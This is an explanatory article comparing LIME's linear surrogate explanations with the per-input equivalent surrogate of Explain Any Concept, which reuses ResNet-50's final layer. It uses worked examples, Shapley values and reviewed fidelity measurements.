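# Linear surrogate explanations such as LIME and surrogates that reuse a network's own layers: which approximates the network better

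## Explaining one prediction by fitting a simpler model

A surrogate explanation accounts for a neural network's prediction with a simpler model. An image classifier passes a photograph through millions of learned numbers, and inspecting them reveals almost nothing about why it labelled one picture a wolf and another a husky. Researchers therefore fit a small, readable model, called the surrogate, to the behaviour of the network, called the target model, and interpret the surrogate instead. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, give the example of using a logistic regression, whose coefficients a person can interpret, as a surrogate for an uninterpretable network.

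A global surrogate has to match the target model across all the inputs of interest, while a local surrogate has to match it only on variations of one input, such as copies of a photograph with different parts hidden. The local task is easier for the same reason that a straight line follows a curve well over a short stretch, but a local surrogate may be useless for another photograph.

### The network to be explained

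Papers on surrogate explanations often use ResNet-50 as the network to be explained. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained it and related networks on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50's computation has three stages.

The first and by far the largest is the feature extractor. A long stack of convolutional layers turns the image into a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, and an average over the 49 positions leaves a single list of 2,048 numbers. This list is the feature vector, written *h* below. Next comes the final layer, a matrix *W* with one row per class and a bias *b* with one entry per class:

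$$\ell = Wh + b$$

The 1,000 numbers in ℓ are the logits, one raw score for each class. For ResNet-50 the matrix and bias together hold about 2.05 million numbers. Last, the softmax turns logits into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Every class's probability has the same denominator, so the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. A class whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable, whatever the other 998 logits are. The logarithm of that ratio, here 2, is the log-odds.

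The final layer and the softmax can be written in one line. The feature extractor is most of what is hard to explain, and it also performs nearly all of the roughly 3.8 billion multiply-add operations needed to process one image.

### LIME on an image

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known local surrogate, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to submit inputs and collect outputs, so it works equally well on a neural network, a random forest or a program whose code is secret. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original paper by January 2025.

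LIME first divides the image into segments, usually superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the public code's default behaviour, and in its experiments an image was divided into roughly 100 segments. The code then generates 1,000 random masks. Each mask has one entry per segment, either 1 to keep the segment or 0 to hide it, chosen independently with equal probability. The 2016 paper painted hidden segments grey, while the code by default fills each one with its own average colour.

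Each mask produces an altered photograph. LIME runs all of these photographs through the target model and records the probability of the class being explained. It gives more weight to photographs closer to the original, meaning those with fewer hidden segments. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the recorded probabilities from the masks. The regression's coefficients, one per segment, are the explanation, and the usual display highlights the five segments with the largest positive coefficients.

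In symbols, with *x* the original image, *z* a mask and $x_z$ the image after masking, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the target model's probability for the chosen class, and *g* is a candidate surrogate from a family *G* of models simple enough to read. For linear LIME that family consists of

$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

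where *d* is the number of segments, $w_0$ is the intercept and $w_i$ is the coefficient of segment *i*. The sum is the loss: the squared gap between surrogate and target model, added up over the sampled masks. The proximity weight $\pi_x(z)$ is large for masks near the original and falls off as $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where *D* is a distance between the masked and the unmasked image and the width σ sets how fast the weight drops. The last term, Ω(*g*), is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it a hard limit: zero for a surrogate with at most *K* non-zero coefficients, infinite for any other. An exact search under that limit is intractable, so they let the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, choose *K* segments, and then refitted the coefficients of those segments by ordinary least squares.

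Implementations depart from this recipe. The default code that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any. The LIME base class in Captum, a library of explanation tools for PyTorch, draws 50 samples by default. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) treats LIME as one combination of interchangeable parts, namely the segmentation, the sampling and the surrogate. A claim that some method beats LIME may therefore depend on which version of LIME was tested.

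The surrogate is linear in the mask, not in the pixels. ResNet-50 takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, about 150,000 numbers, whereas the surrogate receives perhaps 100 zeros and ones. None of these inputs represents a slightly darker sky or a shifted edge, so the surrogate can't predict how such changes would affect the network's output. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An explanation based on which superpixels are present or absent will not reveal that the classifier relies on the sepia tone. The mask causes this limitation, so a more flexible surrogate that took the same mask as input would share it.

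LIME also usually fits the softmax probability of one class at a time, so explaining a second class requires a second regression. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on Google's Inception network. For one photograph, the network gave probabilities of 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador, and they produced a separate explanation for each class. The explanation for electric guitar highlighted the fretboard, which helps explain why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

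### Three segments, worked through

Suppose a photograph of a beagle has only three segments: the dog's head, its body and the grass. Three segments allow eight masks, few enough to query the network on all of them. The probabilities in the second column below are invented for illustration, and the remaining columns are calculated from them.

| Mask (head, body, grass) | Network's probability of "beagle" | Proximity weight | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, proximity weights |
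|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.0003 | −0.07 | −0.30 |

If the sample contains all eight masks, weighted equally, and there is no complexity penalty, a segment's least-squares coefficient is the average probability when the segment is visible minus the average when it is hidden. (Garreau and Mardaoui derive an equivalent formula for LIME with a very wide proximity kernel.) The probability averages 0.55 over the four masks that show the head and 0.09 over the four that hide it, so the head's coefficient is 0.46. The coefficient is 0.45 − 0.19 = 0.26 for the body and 0.35 − 0.29 = 0.06 for the grass, and the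 intercept is −0.07. According to this explanation, the head matters most, the body about half as much, and the grass hardly at all.

That ordering is sensible, but the fit is imperfect. For the whole photograph, the surrogate gives 0.71 and the network gives 0.88. In these invented numbers, the grass adds 0.24 to the network's output when the head and body are both visible, and nothing otherwise. A sum of three separate contributions cannot represent that interaction.

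The proximity weights in the third column come from the code's default formula, which uses the cosine distance between the mask and a list of ones, with a width of 0.25. With these weights, the coefficients are 0.59, 0.39 and 0.13, and the intercept is −0.30. The surrogate is now closer to the network on the original photograph, where it gives 0.81 and the network gives 0.88. It is much worse on the fully hidden photograph, where it gives a probability of −0.30, which is possible because linear regression does not restrict its output to between zero and one.

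### Shapley values on the same image

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is another way to score the segments, and it needs no surrogate. Suppose all the segments start hidden and are revealed one at a time in some order. Revealing a segment changes the network's probability, and the segment's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

Three segments have six orders. In two of them the head comes first and raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.34, a gain of 0.30. In one it follows the body, for a gain of 0.50, and in one it follows the grass, for 0.30 again. In the remaining two it comes last and takes the probability from 0.14 to 0.88, a gain of 0.74. The average is 0.48. The same count gives 0.28 for the body and 0.08 for the grass. The three values sum to 0.84, exactly the distance from the hidden image (0.04) to the full one (0.88). The general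 formula, as Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, state it in slightly different notation, groups the orders by the set *S* of segments already visible:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr]$$

Here *u*(*S*) is the network's probability when only the segments in *S* are visible.

The Shapley values (0.48, 0.28, 0.08) match neither set of LIME coefficients. But Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's linear regression on masks returns the Shapley values exactly if one drops the complexity penalty and chooses the right proximity weights. For three segments, those weights are equal on the six masks that hide one or two segments and infinite on the other two, so the surrogate must agree with the network on the full and the empty image. LIME's own weights are a heuristic choice and do not guarantee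 Shapley values.

Computing exact Shapley values for 100 segments requires a full pass through the network for each of about 10³⁰ masks. Sampling a limited number of orders reduces the number of passes, but Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, point out that each pass still takes a lot of computation when the network is large. They therefore run the target model on a small set of masks, train a surrogate that needs little computation on the outputs, and compute Shapley values from the surrogate. Any error in the surrogate then carries over into the explanation. With a linear surrogate, revealing a segment always adds that segment's coefficient, whatever else is visible, so the Shapley values are the coefficients. In the example, using the equal-weights surrogate in place of the network would give Shapley values of 0.46, 0.26 and 0.06.

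### What counts as accurate

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target model's on the same inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines it in terms of the average squared difference between the two probabilities, and insists that the figure is meaningful only if one states which inputs the average covers. In the beagle example, which surrogate is more accurate depends on how the eight masks are weighted. When they are weighted equally, the average squared error is 0.009 for the equal-weights surrogate and 0.023 for the proximity-weighted one. When they are weighted by proximity, the errors are 0.012 for the equal-weights surrogate and 0.007 for the proximity-weighted one.

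Faithfulness is how well the explanation shown to a person reflects what the target model computes, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe as its true reasoning process. A surrogate can reproduce all of the model's outputs through a different computation, so high fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Some papers use the term loosely, though. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classifies agreement between the surrogate's and the model's outputs as "output faithfulness". Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness as reflecting the internal computation but measure it by the gap between a surrogate's outputs and the model's.

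LIME fits its regression to the network's outputs and uses none of its layers. Sun and colleagues train a surrogate that feeds the output of a small trainable front end into the network's own final layer. They expect it to approximate the network more closely than LIME does because it reuses part of the network.

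## A surrogate that keeps the network's final layer

Sun and colleagues call their surrogate a per-input equivalent (PIE). They train a new one for each image, and it only has to match the target model's outputs on masked copies of that image. Training the PIE is the second of three phases in their method, Explain Any Concept (EAC). In the first phase, a segmentation model picks out the concepts in the image. In the third, EAC estimates each concept's Shapley value by querying the surrogate instead of the target model.

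### Choosing the concepts

LIME's superpixels follow colour, so they may split a brown and white beagle into several pieces that have no names. Sun and colleagues wanted units that a person would recognise, such as a head or a train. They take these units from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large pretrained network that outlines objects in an image without classifying them. If SAM returns *n* regions, a mask for that image is a list of *n* zeros and ones.

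Unlike superpixels, SAM's regions do not tile the image. *ShapBPT* (2026), which proposes another way of dividing images for Shapley values, points out that many of them overlap. This makes some masks ambiguous. Suppose SAM outlines the whole beagle as one concept and its head as another, and the mask keeps the dog but hides the head. The target model receives a headless dog if the code blanks out every hidden concept, but the whole dog if the code reveals every kept concept. Pixels outside all the regions are always visible under the first rule and always hidden under the second. Sun and colleagues' description fits either rule. Hasić, in *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, builds a later method on EAC and adds a residual segment for whatever SAM left out.

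EAC also segments the image only once, so if SAM misses a region that matters to the target model, no later step can recover it. *ShapBPT* attributes the same weakness to LIME.

SAM can be used without PIE, however. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) applies LIME to regions from a segmentation model such as SAM, and lets the user choose whether a car counts as one segment or as separate doors and windshield. Comparing EAC with superpixel-based LIME therefore changes both the segments and the surrogate.

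### Why use a stand-in at all

Monte Carlo sampling estimates Shapley values from a random selection of masks. Each sample needs two outputs from the target model, one with the concept and one without it. Sun and colleagues use 50,000 samples. They do not state whether that is per concept or per image, though their formula has a fixed number of samples for each concept. If the 50,000 is per concept, an image with 30 concepts needs 3 million outputs.

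They report that ResNet-50 took more than 24 hours to process one image this way. Three million passes in 24 hours would be about 35 a second, which is plausible for ResNet-50 handling images one at a time. If its front end is a single linear layer, a PIE surrogate for the same 30 concepts needs roughly 2.1 million multiply-add operations per pass, about 1,800 times fewer than ResNet-50's 3.8 billion. Nearly all of the surrogate's operations are in the final layer. PIE cut the processing time per image to between 203 and 252 seconds.

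Another way to avoid the heavy computation is to give up Shapley values. Hasić describes a method that reveals each concept alone on a blank image, then removes each concept alone from the full image, and adds the two changes in the target model's probability. It needs no surrogate and took 1.6 seconds per image on average, against 60 seconds for EAC. But it ignores every partial combination of concepts. In the beagle example, it would count the 0.30 that the head adds by itself and the 0.74 lost when the head disappears from the full photograph, but not the 0.50 that the head adds when only the body is visible.

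### The front end and the frozen layer

Sun and colleagues define the surrogate as

$$f'(\mathbf{b}) = f_{fc}(h(\mathbf{b})), \qquad h : \{0,1\}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$$

The bold **b** is the mask, not the bias *b* of the final layer. The front end *h* turns the mask into *m* numbers that replace the feature vector, so *m* is 2,048 for ResNet-50. The function $f_{fc}$ is the target model's final layer, with its weights frozen.

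The mask (1, 1, 0), for example, keeps the beagle's head and body and hides the grass. To process it, ResNet-50 needs an altered photograph, which its convolutional layers turn into a feature vector. The surrogate's front end instead produces 2,048 numbers directly from the mask's three values. Both then apply the same final layer, followed by the softmax.

The internal structure of *h* is less clear. In describing their settings, Sun and colleagues call it "a simple linear neural network learning scheme" and give no formula. Zaval and Ozer (2024), in *Improving the Explain-Any-Concept by Introducing Nonlinearity to the Trainable Surrogate Model*, link to the public code and describe the original front end as one trainable linear layer with no activation function, meaning no nonlinear step. Hasić likewise describes EAC as relying on "a surrogate linear model".

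If that is right, the front end has a column of 2,048 numbers for each concept and adds up the columns of the visible concepts, perhaps with a constant column that is always included. For 30 concepts, it has 61,440 numbers to fit, not counting the constant column, while LIME would fit 31 for a single class. The final layer's 2.05 million numbers stay frozen. That layer is also linear, so the softmax is the only nonlinear step in the surrogate.

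Zaval and Ozer suspected that a single linear layer could not model a deep feature extractor well. They replaced it with two linear layers and an activation function between them, and kept the frozen final layer.

### Training the front end

The training data come from the target model. Sun and colleagues sample masks, hide the corresponding concepts in the image, run the target model on each altered image and record its whole probability distribution. For ResNet-50 that means 1,000 numbers per mask, where LIME usually keeps one. They then fit *h* by minimising the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They do not write the loss out, but for full distributions its usual form is

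$$L = -\sum_{\mathbf{b}} \sum_k p_k(\mathbf{b}) \, \log p'_k(\mathbf{b})$$

where $p_k(\mathbf{b})$ is the target model's probability for class *k* on the masked image and $p'_k(\mathbf{b})$ is the surrogate's.

Suppose there are only two classes, "beagle" and "other". On the mask (1, 1, 0), the target model gives "beagle" a probability of 0.64. A surrogate that also gives 0.64 has a loss of 0.65, the lowest possible on this mask. A surrogate that gives 0.50 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 0.95 has a loss of 1.11. Because the minimum isn't zero, the loss alone doesn't show how good the fit is.

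The frozen layer affects training even though it never changes. For a single mask, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the surrogate's probability minus the target model's. If the surrogate gives the beagle 0.50, that slope is −0.14. To find out how the 2,048 numbers from the front end should change, the training procedure multiplies these differences by the final layer's matrix *W*, transposed:

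$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W^{\top}(p' - p)$$

If the front end is linear, a step of plain gradient descent then moves the head and body columns in the direction of the beagle's row in *W* and away from the rows of classes that the surrogate had given too much probability. The grass column does not change, because its entry in the mask is zero.

The loss compares only output probabilities. Sun and colleagues intend the front end to produce a feature vector "with the same semantics" as the target model's, but the training data they describe does not include the target model's feature vectors for the masked images.

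They give a learning rate of 0.008 but do not state the optimiser or the number of passes through the training data. Zaval and Ozer used Adam, 50 passes and a learning rate of 0.001 when they trained the original front end alongside their own. The original optimiser and number of passes may have been different.

### Shapley values from the surrogate

Once the surrogate is ready, the target model is no longer needed. For each concept *i*, EAC draws *K* random sets of other concepts and averages the change in the surrogate's output when concept *i* joins them:

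$$\hat{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[\hat{u}(S_k \cup \{i\}) - \hat{u}(S_k)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{u}(S)$ is the surrogate's probability for the class that the target model originally predicted, with only the concepts in *S* visible.

A plain average of this kind approaches the Shapley value only if the sampling makes every set size equally likely. If every set is equally likely instead, medium-sized sets dominate. Using the network's own probabilities, the first scheme gives 0.48 for the beagle's head and the second gives 0.46, a small gap that could be larger with more concepts. Sun and colleagues do not specify how they draw the sets.

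Sampling adds little random error to the Shapley values. Each change in probability lies between −1 and 1, so with 50,000 independent samples per concept the standard error is at most 0.0045. If the sampling scheme is correct, any larger error must come from the surrogate.

As its explanation, EAC displays the set of concepts whose Shapley values have the largest sum and hides the rest of the image. Read literally, this rule keeps every concept with a positive value, however small. All three segments of the beagle photograph have positive values, so the rule would display the whole photograph.

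### Details that remain unconfirmed

Sun and colleagues released their code in a repository named samshap, last updated in December 2023. Its instructions cover downloading SAM and running a demonstration that explains ResNet-50's prediction for a hummingbird, but they don't include training settings.

The number of training masks is therefore unconfirmed, since Sun and colleagues mention only "a few training samples". It matters for any comparison with LIME, whose default image code uses 1,000 masks, because a surrogate fitted to more of the target model's outputs has an advantage unrelated to its design. A front end with 61,440 adjustable numbers could also fit a small set of masks very closely and still do badly on new ones.

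It is also unclear exactly which surrogates Sun and colleagues used as baselines for PIE. They describe one only as "a standard linear surrogate model". That could be a regression on one class's probability, as in LIME. It could also be a linear layer that maps the mask to all 1,000 logits, followed by a softmax and trained with cross-entropy. In that case, almost the only difference from PIE would be the frozen layer.

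Another baseline is the PIE surrogate with "parameter sharing" disabled, so it does not use the target model's final-layer weights. Its final layer may have been initialized randomly and then trained, which would add about 2 million parameters to fit. A bad score would then suggest that there was too little training data. Or the final layer may have stayed frozen at random values, so that the front end's output passed through a layer unrelated to the target model. In that case, a bad score would suggest that the layer was unsuitable.

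### The argument that PIE should beat LIME

Sun and colleagues compare PIE with LIME in a single short paragraph, separate from their experiments. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. LIME's surrogate is a linear model, which is "not expressive enough to approximate the target model".
2. LIME learns the relation between the target model's input and its output.
3. PIE retains the target model's final layer.

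They conclude that PIE "shall generally enable more accurate approximation of the target model".

A linear model is too weak only if the target model's output on masked copies of one image differs substantially from every linear function of the mask. A poor fit by one version of LIME would not show this, because its proximity weights or a small sample could be the cause. The claim also depends on which output is being approximated, since probabilities may be far from linear in the mask even when the log-odds are close to linear. The weakness favours PIE only if the PIE surrogate can represent some of what the linear model cannot.

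The remark about input and output describes how LIME works. It distinguishes LIME from PIE only if PIE uses information about the target model that masks and outputs do not supply. The frozen layer is the only part of PIE's design that could supply such information.

PIE keeps ResNet-50's final layer by construction. Keeping it improves the approximation only if the front end produces inputs that the layer turns into the right logits for masks outside the training set, and if the layer makes this easier than learning the whole mapping from mask to logits. The layer was trained together with the feature extractor that PIE discards, so the assumption that it helps behind a different front end needs support.

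The conclusion is about fidelity, and "generally" means it applies across images and target models. Testing it requires giving both surrogates the same concepts and training masks, then comparing their outputs with the target model's on masks not used in training.

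## When a linear surrogate is too weak

Sun and colleagues' first premise is that a linear model is too simple to approximate the target model. Whether that is true depends on which photographs the approximation has to cover. No linear model matches a deep network on every photograph, but one can exactly match the logits of a network such as ResNet-50 on photographs that differ little enough from the original. On the masked photographs that LIME generates, the fit depends on interactions, where the effect of showing one concept depends on which others are visible.

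### Every photograph, or only near-copies

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) calls it "hopeless" to fit a readable model to the whole of a complicated one. LIME instead fits a new surrogate for each input, so the failure of a global fit is not evidence against LIME.

Some tasks are easy enough for a global linear fit to work. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained a small network and a logistic regression to tell ankle boots from bags in 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images. The network labelled 99.9% of the test images correctly and the logistic regression 99.7%. With two classes, the models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they must have agreed on at least 99.5% of the images. On coats and pullovers the accuracies were 86.8% and 83.9%, which guarantees agreement on only about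 70%.

Their main result concerns the opposite extreme, the immediate surroundings of one input. Most image networks use ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For a given photograph, some ReLUs pass their input and the others output zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, each layer only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, and the whole chain collapses into one linear function of the pixels *x*:

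$$\ell = \hat{W}x + \hat{b}$$

The matrix $\hat{W}$ and the vector $\hat{b}$ depend on the pattern. The images that share a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, and inside it the log-odds between any two classes are exactly linear in the pixels. OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, computes the linear function for each region. ResNet-50's log-odds are also linear within each region, because its other operations before the softmax are linear or piecewise linear once training has ended.

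These regions may be very small. The boots-and-bags network had only ten hidden units, so it had at most 1,024 patterns, and Chu and colleagues counted 78 in use. Even for this network, OpenBox gave an image and its nearest neighbour identical explanations only about half the time. ResNet-50 has millions of ReLU outputs, and changing a few pixels will usually switch some of them on or off.

Chu and colleagues also compared LIME's predictions with the network's on 600 test images from each pair of classes. LIME's predictions were fairly close on boots and bags but far off on coats and pullovers, and some of its predicted probabilities fell outside the range from zero to one. The network's logits are linear immediately around each of these images, but LIME fits probabilities over a wider neighbourhood, where the logits are not guaranteed to be linear.

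### Hiding a segment is a large change

If LIME divides a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into 100 segments, the smallest change a mask can make is to replace one segment, or about 500 pixels. A typical mask hides about 50 segments, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 masks hides fewer than 30 is below 2%.

The proximity weights do little to correct this. Nearly three-quarters of the masks hide between 45 and 55 segments, and the default formula gives them weights from 0.59 (45 hidden) to 0.42 (55 hidden).

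A linear function that is accurate at the original photograph can be useless far from it. When Garreau and Mardaoui gradually faded a photograph into a copy with every segment replaced by its average colour, the output of Google's Inception network did not follow a straight line. They also show that the gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change, can be close to zero where the network is very confident. A linear model built from that gradient would predict almost no change however much of the picture was removed.

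The fill colour matters too. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, describe a photograph that Inception classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. They divided it into 11 segments and hid all but the most important one. When they filled each hidden segment with its average colour, the probability of Eskimo dog was still 77%, probably because outlines remained visible between the flat patches. When they used black instead, the top prediction became Siberian husky, at 59%.

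The same photograph shows an interaction between its two most important segments, which were largely redundant. LIME gave them coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3, so revealing the second when the first was already visible should have added 0.3 to the probability. It added only 0.04, from 0.77 to 0.81.

### Two wheels, four masks

The simplest interactions involve two concepts. Suppose the only concepts in a photograph of a bicycle are its two wheels, and a network gives "bicycle" a probability of 1 when both wheels are visible and "unicycle" a probability of 1 when exactly one is. There are four masks, and the fits below weight them equally.

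| Mask (front wheel, back wheel) | "Bicycle" | Best linear fit | "Unicycle" | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

For "bicycle" the best linear fit is $-0.25 + 0.5b_1 + 0.5b_2$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the mask entries for the two wheels. For "unicycle" it is the constant 0.5, so LIME would give both wheels zero weight even though the output depends on both. Showing the front wheel raises the output by 1 if the back wheel is hidden and lowers it by 1 if the back wheel is visible, so its average effect is zero.

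The usual measure of such a fit is R-squared, the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \bigl(f(x_z) - \bar{f}\bigr)^2}$$

The numerator adds up the surrogate's squared errors over the masks. The denominator does the same for a constant prediction equal to the target model's average output, $\bar{f}$. A perfect surrogate has an R-squared of 1, a surrogate no better than the constant has 0, and a worse one has a negative value. For "bicycle" the two sums are 0.25 and 0.75, so R-squared is 2/3. For "unicycle" both sums are 1 and R-squared is 0. (These figures are for a linear fit to the probability itself, and a softmax after the linear step would change them.)

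A change of notation shows where the missing third went. Let $s_i$ be +1 if wheel *i* is visible and −1 if it is hidden. Then

$$\text{bicycle} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 s_1 + \tfrac14 s_2 + \tfrac14 s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{unicycle} = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 s_1 s_2$$

With equal weights, the terms are uncorrelated, and each term other than the constant contributes the square of its coefficient to the variance. A linear surrogate can reproduce the terms with a single $s_i$ but not the products, so its best R-squared is the share of the variance that comes from the single-$s_i$ terms. That share is two-thirds for "bicycle" and zero for "unicycle". This holds for any number of concepts. In the beagle example, where the grass matters only when the head and body are both visible, the share is 0.89.

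The share falls quickly when an output needs many concepts at once. If a probability is 1 only when all of *p* concepts are visible and 0 otherwise, the best linear fit has

$$R^2 = \frac{p}{2^p - 1}$$

R-squared is 0.43 for three concepts and 0.16 for five. With five, only one random mask in 32 shows every concept, so the output is nearly always zero and the squared error is small in absolute terms. R-squared is still low because the linear model misses most of the little variation there is.

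Changing the weights on the masks can turn a poor fit score into a good one. In the wheel example, LIME's default formula gives a mask a weight of 1 when nothing is hidden, 0.50 when one wheel is hidden and 0.0003 when both are. The last mask therefore has almost no effect on the fit, and a linear function of two variables can match any values on the other three. For "unicycle" the fit becomes roughly $2 - b_1 - b_2$, with a weighted R-squared of 0.997 instead of 0. But this function gives a probability of 2 for the photograph with both wheels hidden.

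### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME draws its masks at random, so a poor fit could come from an unlucky sample. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that for images the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of masks grows, and gave a formula for them. Their guarantee is loose because the number of masks it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of segments. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a comparable formula for text.

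To see whether the limiting values make sense, Garreau and Mardaoui applied the formula to a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright enough, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one segment, that segment's coefficient is 1 and all the others are 0. If the shape extends over *p* segments and the proximity kernel is wide, each of those segments has a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 0.5 for two segments, as in the bicycle example. LIME finds the right segments, but its coefficients shrink as the shape spreads over more of them, even if only a few pixels cross a boundary.

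If the target model is linear in the pixels, each coefficient exactly equals the change in output from replacing that segment with its fill colour, whatever the kernel width.

The version of LIME for tables of numbers does worse. By default, it sorts each feature's values into four bins, and a mask entry records only whether a sampled value falls in the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed this version on linear models. In one experiment, the model was $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that had no effect. LIME correctly gave those eight coefficients close to zero, but it gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally. When the researchers reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ vanished as well.

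Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the surrogate's error at the original input is in general not zero, however many samples LIME draws. The error arises because the bins discard the exact feature values. It cannot come from the target model's complexity, because the target in this analysis is itself linear. A low fidelity score for tabular LIME is therefore weak evidence that linear models lack expressive power. In a second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they extended the analysis to other target models and found misleading artefacts for those that divide the input space into boxes, as decision trees do.

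For real image networks, Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with a linear approximation built from gradients averaged along the path from the photograph to its fully masked copy. They took each method's top five segments and divided the number of segments in both lists by the number in either. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer trained on small CIFAR-10 images, 0.71 for a 12-layer network on the same data, and 0.35 for Inception on full-sized photographs, where a random choice would give about 0.05. Deeper networks seem to depart further from linearity between the photograph and its masked copy, although the overlap compares rankings and doesn't measure fidelity.

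### Measured fidelity

Narrowing LIME's kernel to reduce the influence of samples far from the original can make the surrogate worse. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest's predictions on a table of wine measurements and found that every coefficient became zero when they used a kernel width of 0.1 instead of the default 0.75. Masks are discrete, so there is nothing between the unaltered input and an input with one part hidden. As the kernel narrows, nearly all the weight falls on the unaltered input, and a constant fits that one point perfectly.

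Their alternative, S-LIME, fades segments instead of removing them. Each mask entry becomes a random number between 1 − σ and 1, and each segment becomes a blend of its original pixels and black. All samples have equal weight. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of the target model with respect to the fading. The table gives the average R-squared of both methods, in each case at the neighbourhood width that gave the best average. For images, the surrogates could use at most ten segments.

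| Target model | Data | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 images | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 images | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| AlexNet | MNIST handwritten digits | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| VGG16 | MNIST handwritten digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ResNet | FordA time series | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Network with one hidden layer | Diabetes table | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | Diabetes table | 0.99 | 1.00 |
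| Logistic regression | Compas table | 0.42 | 1.00 |

On images, LIME's linear surrogate accounted for a little over half of the variation in the network's output. The ten-segment limit may explain some of the shortfall. The two logistic regressions have log-odds that are exactly linear in the features. LIME fitted one almost perfectly but scored only 0.42 on the other, so a poor fit can occur even without a deep network.

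S-LIME's surrogate is also linear, yet it usually scored much higher. The comparison favours S-LIME, though, because Gaudel and colleagues define R-squared over the neighbourhood that the surrogate learns from, and S-LIME can choose one in which every segment is only slightly faded. A good fit there shows that the network is nearly linear for small changes, but not how its output changes when the dog's head is removed, which is what a Shapley value measures.

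Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner (2024) also found, in *EXPLORE*, that where the samples lie makes a large difference. They trained a network to sort fetal heart recordings into three health classes from five features. LIME's surrogate approximated the boundaries between classes poorly in 215 of 426 test cases, often assigning fewer than 60% of nearby points to the same class as the network. A newer method, ROLEX, also fits a simple surrogate such as a ridge regression, but it draws its samples around the nearest class boundary and had the same problem in only 75 cases. Those 75 included cases with several boundaries close together, which a single straight boundary cannot follow.

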